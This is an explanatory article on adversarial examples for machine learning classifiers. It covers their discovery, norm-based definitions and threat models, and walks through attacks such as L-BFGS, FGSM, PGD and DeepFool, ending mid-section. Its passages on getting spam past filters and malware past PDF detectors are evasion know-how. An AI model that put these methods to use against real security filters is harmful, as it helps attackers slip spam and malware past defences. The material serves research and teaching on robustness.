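# Adversarial examples: what they are, why they fool classifiers, and how adversarial training defends against them

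## What are adversarial examples, and how were they discovered?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing its correct label, and that a machine learning model labels wrongly even though it labelled the original correctly. For example, a program that recognised the animal in a photograph might report a different animal, often with high confidence, when given an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Most of the research concerns photographs, but spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a Pong-playing program that moved its paddle down instead of up because of changes to its input too slight for a person to notice.

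### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files record each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range. The whole list, written x, defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Altering the image moves the point, and the change added to x is called the perturbation, written δ.

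A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each possible class, such as "panda" or "ostrich". The class with the highest score is the label. A neural network computes the scores by passing the numbers through layers of simple operations, which depend on its parameters, written θ. There can be millions of parameters. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as the network's confidence in each class.

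Training sets the parameters. It needs a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is one number for how badly the network does on image x when the correct label is y. The common choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label: a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little, and moves each parameter a small step the other way:

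θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the step size. The procedure repeats this over the training images, many times, until the loss is low.

We can also differentiate the loss with respect to the image, holding the parameters fixed. The result, ∂L/∂x, is the input gradient. For a 784-pixel image it has 784 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. If the entry for some pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Training uses the parameter gradient to change the network so that the loss falls, while an attacker uses the input gradient to change the image so that the loss rises. The attack takes little computation, because the algorithm that computes the parameter gradient (backpropagation) also computes the input gradient.

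If a network labels one image "cat" and another "dog", the label must switch somewhere between them. The set of inputs where it switches is the decision boundary. A two-class linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, has a flat boundary, while a neural network's boundary can bend in complicated ways. The distance from an image to the nearest part of the boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. The study of adversarial examples is mostly about how short that distance is and why.

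Researchers test a classifier on images it was not trained on. Its clean accuracy is the share of these images that it labels correctly when they are unaltered. Most of the evidence comes from three datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
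| ImageNet (the competition set) | colour photographs of many kinds of object | varies; networks often take a 224 × 224 crop | 150,528 for that crop | 1,000 | about 1.3 million |

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were making adversarial examples years before anyone used the term. A simple statistical spam filter is a linear classifier that gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers can get a message through by adding enough words with negative weights, and the recipient can still read the sales pitch.

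In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and an attacker. The attacker incurs a penalty for each feature of the message it changes and earns a reward if the filter lets the message pass. It looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest total penalty, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the reward. They note that a spammer will not rewrite an email so much that it no longer sells the product. Later work on images similarly limits the change and searches for the most damaging one within that limit.

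An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes a demonstration he gave in 2004. When he padded a spam message with random words, 0.04% of the copies were delivered. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a remote image that revealed whether it had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter. He thought the attack was impractical because a user could stop it by turning off remote images.

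In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek ran a larger test on filters trained with half a million Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Words that are frequent in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better, and 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters tested. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. Such an attacker first finds the decision boundary by taking a legitimate message and a spam message and turning one into the other a word at a time until the label flips. This leaves two messages that differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The attacker can then try adding each dictionary word to the one that the filter only just blocks.

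In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its early contributors, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many later papers date the subject from 2014 and rediscover what security researchers already knew. By 2010, on their account, researchers knew that linear classifiers were vulnerable but still hoped that nonlinear ones, whose boundaries can curve around the data, would resist attack. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this. They built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, and the strongest attack they could think of succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. They guessed that the detector's nonlinear transformation of the input was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that a nonlinear one was secure. An attacker also doesn't need to invert the transformation,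 because the gradient of the classifier's score already gives the direction in which to change the input.

Šrndić and Laskov also co-authored *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which settled the matter. The method starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient of the detector's score downhill towards "legitimate", while staying within a set distance of the original. The detectors counted keywords in the PDF, and since it is hard to remove content from a PDF without breaking it, the attacker could only add keywords. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough. A nonlinear support vector machine (a classifier that can draw a curved boundary) took more. Neural networks looked much stronger, largely because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction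 to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files got the attack moving again. For years afterwards, researchers working on image classifiers made the same mistake of taking a stalled attack for robustness.

The same paper contains a toy example on MNIST, where small changes spread over a handwritten 3 made a classifier label it a 7. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. But Biggio and colleagues were not particularly interested in making changes invisible, because a malware author needs the file to keep working and cares little about how it looks.

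### The ostrich

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples while trying to understand what deep networks learn (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to find meaningful changes, perhaps in the background or the shape of the object. Such changes would have shown what the network relied on, but the ones they found were almost invisible.

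In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Christian Szegedy and his colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give an image a wrong label of their choice, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Their best-known target was AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. They altered images that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it labelled every altered image in their published figure "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. They report choosing the examples at random, without picking out the successes.

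Other networks were also vulnerable. On MNIST, two small networks that misclassified only about 1.6% of ordinary test digits fell to 0% accuracy under perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Linear classifiers failed too, so depth was not the cause. A car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on unlabelled YouTube images, stopped recognising cars in perturbed images. Szegedy and colleagues report that, for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

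That is a strong claim for a short paper. Some of its evidence was pictures rather than counts. For convolutional networks, which were then taking over computer vision, the paper reported results on AlexNet but none yet on MNIST. Later experiments confirmed the claim.

Adversarial examples surprised people because they broke an assumption that Szegedy and colleagues spell out. If a network labels an image correctly, it should also give the correct class high confidence for every image within some small distance. Few researchers had thought this needed checking, since imperceptible changes do not alter what an image shows, and many older machine learning methods depend on this kind of smoothness. Engineers were even training networks on slightly deformed copies of each image to make them steadier. Researchers expected inputs close to the training examples to be easy, and debated whether deep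 networks could handle distant ones, such as an object seen from a new viewpoint, where the pixels are all different.

A network can label more than 98% of new digits correctly even if nearly every one of them has a close neighbour that it gets wrong. This is possible because clean accuracy is an average over the images that people actually produce, and doesn't measure how the network handles the points around them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers. There is a fraction as close as you like to any point on a line, yet a point picked at random will almost never be one. Adversarial examples might likewise be so rare that a test set never contains one, and still lie close to every image in it. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

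They were also puzzled that some of the altered images fooled networks they had trained separately, on different data. This made it harder to explain the fragile spots as accidents of a particular training run.

### The panda

The best-known example came a year later, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested GoogLeNet, which had just won several categories of the 2014 ImageNet competition. Codewords' *Neural networks are magical* reports that its top five guesses included the right class 94% of the time. They computed the input gradient for a photograph of a panda, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of that sign. The two photographs look the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%,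 according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the result.

After GoogLeNet rescales pixel values, a perturbation of 0.007 is about one step of an 8-bit image file. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that this change is too small to save in a standard PNG. The researchers fed the altered values straight into the network, so the panda shows how sensitive a network can be but is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a real image. Larger perturbations can survive being printed and photographed again, and OpenAI describes a printed photograph of a washer that a classifier labelled "safe" when it was rephotographed with a phone. The panda is also only one picture, and the paper that presented it has better evidence from CIFAR-10, where the same method, with a larger perturbation, made a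 convolutional network mislabel 87% of the altered test images.

Much of the later research tries to answer one of three questions that these results left open. The first is what should count as an adversarial example. A spam message with 150 extra words and a panda image with an invisible change have both crossed a decision boundary, but they have little else in common. Nobody can test the claim that a classifier resists "small" changes without specifying which changes the attacker may make.

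To explain why adversarial examples exist so close to ordinary inputs, Szegedy and colleagues pictured rare pockets of them scattered through the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, with the result that many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

Both groups mixed adversarial examples into their training data and saw some benefit. But Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that, as of 2014, no model had learned to resist these perturbations while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean images.

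## When does an altered input count as an adversarial example?

An altered copy x' of an image x is an adversarial example if a classifier labels x correctly but gives x' a different label, even though x' keeps the true label of x and, ideally, looks the same to a person. Anyone can check the classifier's labels by running it. No formula can compute whether x' keeps the true label or looks the same, because both depend on what people see.

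Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples using an "oracle", the process that produces the true labels for a task, such as a human judge. The oracle extracts the features that matter and then picks a label, much as someone reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background. The altered input x' must stay close to the original x in those features, rather than in pixel values. The oracle can also be a machine, as in an attack they describe on a PDF malware detector, where a virtual machine opened each altered file to check that it was still malicious.

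For photographs, the oracle is a person, and a formula that could replace that person would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose a distance measure placed any two cat pictures closer to each other than either was to a picture of anything else, and did the same for every other class. One labelled picture per class would then be enough to classify every new picture correctly, because each could take the label of the nearest one.

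Researchers settle for a crude substitute. They require the perturbation δ = x' − x to be small:

‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖·‖ is a norm, a rule for measuring size, and ε is the perturbation budget. The images that satisfy the condition form a "norm ball" of radius ε around x, and researchers assume that they all have the same true label as x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the norm and the radius are part of any claim about robustness. A classifier that resists every change within one norm ball may still fail when changes are larger or measured with a different norm.

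### Measuring a perturbation

Most papers use one of three norms. The last two columns of the table apply them to a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled to between 0 and 1. In one column, the attacker changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, a common budget for this dataset. In the other, the attacker changes a single value from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | All values changed by 8/255 | One value changed by 1 |
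|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any value, max \|δᵢ\| | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²) | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | the number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |

The figure of 1.74 is √3,072 × 8/255, the largest ℓ2 distance that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn one black pixel white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. That change alters three colour values by 1 each, so its ℓ2 size is √3, or about 1.73. The ℓ0 norm suits the spam attacks described earlier, where the attacker wants to add only a few whole words.

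An attacker can use a norm in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the budget for the panda and tried to push the loss up within it:

smallest perturbation: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

highest loss: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) is the label that the classifier gives the altered image. The first search gives a distance for each image. If we knew those distances exactly, we could calculate the robust accuracy at any budget ε by finding the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose distance is greater than ε. The average distance is not enough to calculate it. For example, the average is 0.05 if every image has a distance of 0.05, and also if half the images have a distance of 0.01 and the other half 0.09. Alterations within a budget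 of 0.03 can fool the classifier on none of the images in the first case and half of them in the second.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give both measures and note that computing either exactly is usually intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and take the best perturbation it finds. A better attack might find a smaller one, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

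### Which label should the classifier have given?

Papers also disagree about what counts as an error on x'. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Writing h for the classifier's label and c for the true one, they are:

- **Prediction change:** h(x') ≠ h(x). The classifier gives the altered input a different label from the original.
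- **Corrupted instance:** h(x') ≠ c(x). The classifier's label for the altered input differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** h(x') ≠ c(x'). The classifier's label for the altered input differs from that input's own true label.

They agree whenever the classifier was right about x and the change left the true label alone. Neither condition is guaranteed. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do not require the classifier to label the original input correctly. Wang and colleagues' formula does not require this either, so a perturbation that corrected a mistake would satisfy the formula.

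Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ in a simple problem about bit strings. Suppose the true label of a random string is "yes" if five particular bits are all 1, but a classifier has learned a stricter rule that requires those five and 95 others to be 1. It outputs "no" for practically every string. To change the output to "yes", an attacker has to switch on every one of those 100 bits that is off, which is about 50 on average. The classifier is therefore very robust by the prediction-change definition, and the corrupted-instance definition gives nearly the same figure. But an attacker can change the true label to "yes" with at most five flips, by switching on whichever of the five bits are off, and the classifier will still output "no".

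Under the first two definitions, an attack can also succeed against a classifier that never errs. If the budget lets an attacker turn a 3 into a 5, a perfect classifier will change its answer, and that change counts as a successful attack. Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, but it requires the true label of x', which for images means asking a person. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still sets out all three definitions, so the field has not settled on one.

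### Threat models

A norm and a budget describe what the attacker can do to the input. A full threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, as in the ostrich example. In malware detection, the only error that matters to the attacker is a malicious file classified as harmless.

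A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters but may be able to send inputs and see the labels or confidences the model returns. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that each query takes time and money, so a black-box threat model often limits the number of queries.

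Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but should not rely on hiding the method. A defence that survives every white-box attack also survives the black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

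They also insist that a claim of robustness is falsifiable only if it specifies a threat model. If researchers claim that a defence resists ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 does not refute them, because such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 size of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. The attack may still show that the defence is of little practical use.

### Permitted changes that alter the true label

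The norm ball is a sound test only if no change within it alters what the image shows. A large enough budget violates this condition. Pixel values between 0 and 1 all lie within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey rectangle. No classifier can recover the original label from that rectangle, because it is the same whether the image showed a cat or a dog.

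Changes well below 0.5 can already alter which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where researchers had reported robustness at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit towards it within the budget. Forty people then judged the results. At least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images at a budget of 0.3, and for 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers, working by hand in an image editor that enforced the 0.4 limit, changed the digit that people saw in 88% of 50 attempts.

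Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a model with a certified defence, meaning a mathematical proof that the model would keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people now gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees only that the model keeps the original label, which was now wrong for many of these images.

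Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples, because the model's output stays the same when the correct label has changed. Of the three definitions, only the error-region one counts them as errors. For digits that people labeled differently after an alteration with a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist perturbations of that size never did. These percentages come from a small set of images, but every robust model the team tested did worse than the undefended one.

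MNIST is an unusual dataset, however, and 0.4 would be a very large budget for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other vision task had models that resisted such large changes. For photographs, they give examples rather than a full experiment. In one, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible on the same photograph. No ℓ2 budget can therefore exclude the pineapple and still include the noise. They also cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on ballot-image classifiers, found that perturbations became noticeable at 16/255, although people can notice a change without seeing a different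 object. A budget of 8/255 is below all these figures.

### Attacks that fall outside the ball

The norm ball also excludes changes that an attacker could easily make undetected. For example, hardly anyone would notice a picture being shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes pixel values from 0 to 1 along the edges between black and white. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same criticism using slight rotations.

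Other attacks are visible. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) mentions researchers who fooled classifiers with patches on stop signs and altered eyeglass frames. An adversarial patch is a small picture that an attacker adds to a scene without changing anything else. One well-known patch, optimised to work from several viewpoints, makes classifiers label the scene a toaster, and it looks somewhat like a toaster to people too. The changed pixels can take any value, so the patched image lies far outside any small ℓ∞ ball around the original, but a person can still see what else is in the picture.

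Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom have to hide their changes. They sort attackers by the constraints they face:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with no change that a person can detect | the panda photograph |
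| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that seems genuine to a person | an advertisement whose soundtrack triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the payload | malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | a strange noise that triggers the assistant when nobody is listening |

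The people watching the boxing match are on the attacker's side and will tolerate a badly cropped picture. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers proposing defences against small perturbations studied toy games unconnected to any specific security problem. They exempt the older work on spam and malware, and they accept that there are reasons other than security to study small perturbations.

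Some researchers have tried to replace the norm with something closer to human vision. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which none of the distances tested matched the point at which people begin to notice a difference. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had more success with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal responses to the two images, which correlated well with how visible the changes were to people. But the version tested relied on AlexNet, which had itself misclassified altered images as ostriches, and the distance may inherit some of the network's faults. *SCOOTER* (2025) uses human judges instead. It concerns "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which can differ from the original by any amount in pixel values as long as a person would still assign the same class.

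### Do the perturbations affect people?

The word "indistinguishable" suggests that a perturbation has no effect on a human viewer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested this on 38 people. Each perturbation was optimised against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The changes were large, at 32 of the 255 brightness levels, but people with time to look still saw the original object. In the experiment, participants saw each image for about 70 milliseconds and had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

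People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. The perturbation might just have spoiled the picture, so the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its match with the picture, and the flipped version rarely fooled the networks. Most participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. In another test, neither of the available answers was correct, and the perturbation influenced which one people picked.

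Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used perturbations of only 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different class, and had to say which looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might have to say which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. With perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to say what one of the perturbed images showed, they made few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

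A rate of 52% is only one choice in fifty above chance, but the effect was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. Because the same pair was used for both questions, the result is good evidence that people were responding to something class-specific and not just to image quality. Earlier studies of human responses to adversarial images, including images that look like abstract patterns, had reached conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines gave the images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer.

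Changing an image by only 2 levels out of 255 can influence a person's perception, so even that change would be too large if "looks the same" meant having no influence. A more usable criterion is that a person with enough time still gives the original label, and Veerabadran's perturbations meet it. The study of time-limited viewers also gives a logical reason not to require imperceptibility. If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for humans, because changing what people see is by definition perceptible.

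### Why researchers still use the norm ball

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum test. Robustness inside the ball is little evidence of robustness to stickers or rotations, but a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. This argument is convincing for an attacker who can edit the image file, since anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones, but less so for someone with a sticker, who cannot adjust every pixel by a few levels.

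The test is also useful outside security. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a search for the worst case might find one directly. For that purpose, it matters little whether anyone would carry out the attack. It also helps that two laboratories using the same norm and budget are testing the same claim.

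Goodfellow was an author of both this defence and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible. The work of Tramèr and colleagues is a harder problem for the norm ball, because it concerns what happens when researchers train models to do well on the test. On MNIST, even models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.1 were worse than an undefended network at noticing when an image had become a different digit. A failure at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is still good evidence of a fault in the classifier, since a person would normally give the altered image its original label. A high score against much larger changes could mean that the classifier has stopped responding to changes that alter the correct label.

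## How are adversarial perturbations computed?

An attack keeps the network's parameters fixed and searches for either the smallest perturbation that changes the label or the perturbation within a size budget that gives the highest loss. Every value in the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. No formula solves either search exactly for a neural network, so most attacks approximate the answer by following the input gradient. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) expect no single attack to be the best on every image and model. For this reason, evaluators often run several.

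An untargeted attack raises L(θ, x + δ, y), the loss for the correct label y. A targeted attack lowers L(θ, x + δ, t), the loss computed as if the attacker's chosen label t were correct. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with more classes, reaching a particular wrong label usually takes a larger perturbation than reaching the nearest one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with every possible target. The ℓ2 size of the perturbation averaged 0.17 for the easiest target, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. An attacker who will accept any wrong label could try every target and keep the smallest perturbation, but on ImageNet that takes 999 attacks per image, so a single untargeted attack is faster, though often less accurate.

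### The L-BFGS search of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

An optimiser can do little with the condition f(x + δ) = t, because the label stays constant until the image crosses the decision boundary and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss for the target label, which changes smoothly:

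minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The constant c controls how heavily the attack penalises large perturbations. If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the image's label, and if c is too low, the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The attack tries several values of c to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For each value, it runs box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves. The "box" is the permitted range of pixel values.

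This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). A network's loss is not convex, so the optimiser can settle in a dip that isn't the lowest one. The procedure is also slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought this made it impractical to generate such examples throughout training.

The search can also fail because the gradient vanishes. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained a network with a softmax that divided the scores by a constant such as 100, then removed the division after training. The network learned scores roughly 100 times larger to compensate. Without the division, its confidence in the winning class was so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero, and L-BFGS could not move from its starting point. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner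 got L-BFGS to move by using the scores from before the softmax, and their own attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image in 2014 with a single gradient computation. Write g for the input gradient at x. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

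δ = ε · sign(g)

Suppose a logistic classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w = (2, −1) and bias 0. It labels an input +1 if the score 2x₁ − x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and its confidence in class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The input (0.3, 0.4) belongs to class +1.

1. The score is 2(0.3) − 0.4 = 0.2, so the label is correct, with a confidence of 0.55 and a loss of 0.598.
2. The input gradient of the loss is −0.45 · w = (−0.90, 0.45), where 0.45 is 1 minus the confidence. Its signs are (−1, +1).
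3. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1) and the altered input is (0.2, 0.5).
4. The new score is 2(0.2) − 0.5 = −0.1. The label flips to −1, and the loss rises to 0.744.

Changing the first input lowered the score by 0.2, and changing the second lowered it by 0.1. The total drop, 0.3, equals ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. No perturbation within the budget can lower the score further, because each input has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it. Since the loss always rises as the score falls, this perturbation also produces the highest possible loss within the budget.

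FGSM therefore finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this classifier, even though the loss is slightly curved. The linear approximation gives a rise in loss of 0.135, while the true rise is 0.146. This error doesn't change the perturbation because the gradient is always a negative multiple of w, so its signs are the same at every point and the attacker needs to compute them only once.

In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change as the input moves. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a perturbation can switch some of them on or off. Two ReLUs are enough to compute the score |x − 0.5| − 0.02 from a single input x. At x = 0.53 the score is 0.01, so the label is +1. The score's gradient is positive there, so the attacker lowers x. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves x to 0.43, where the score rises to 0.05.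 The step skips the region between 0.48 and 0.52, where the classifier would have been wrong.

Even so, one step was enough to fool most classifiers of the time. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, had an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They considered this ε reasonable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people could still read the altered digits. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of them. The error rate of a logistic classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation for the logistic classifier, so 99% is its true worst-case error rate, but a better attack could raise the maxout network's error rate above 89.4%.

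FGSM is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner chose target labels at random and let FGSM use any ε, but it produced the target label only 51% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% of the time on ImageNet. An attack that took many small steps succeeded at least 99% of the time on both.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every small step. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it begins at a random point in the norm ball:

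x⁰ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xᵏ) )

Here α is the step size and k counts the steps. The projection Π returns the image to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel value to within ε of the original, then to between 0 and 1. Although the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, it is usually called projected gradient descent because this is equivalent to descent on the negative loss.

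In the two-input example, suppose the random start is (0.33, 0.36) and α = 0.04. The first three steps lead to (0.29, 0.40), (0.25, 0.44) and (0.21, 0.48). The fourth would reach (0.17, 0.52), but the budget allows only values between 0.2 and 0.4 for the first input and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the second, so the projection moves the point to (0.20, 0.50). This is the same point that FGSM reaches in one step.

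For deep networks, PGD's extra steps make a large difference. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 92.7% on unaltered images, 27.5% under FGSM and 1.2% under seven steps of PGD. A copy of the network trained on FGSM examples kept 90.9% accuracy under FGSM but had 0% under PGD, so testing it with FGSM alone would have made it seem almost immune.

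PGD approximates the highest loss within the budget. Like any gradient ascent method, it can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. It can also run out of steps, or stall where the gradient is zero.

### Minimum-norm attacks

Later attacks returned to the search for the smallest perturbation. As Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current point and moves straight to the boundary that this implies. For a linear classifier with score s, the shortest route has a formula:

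δ = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

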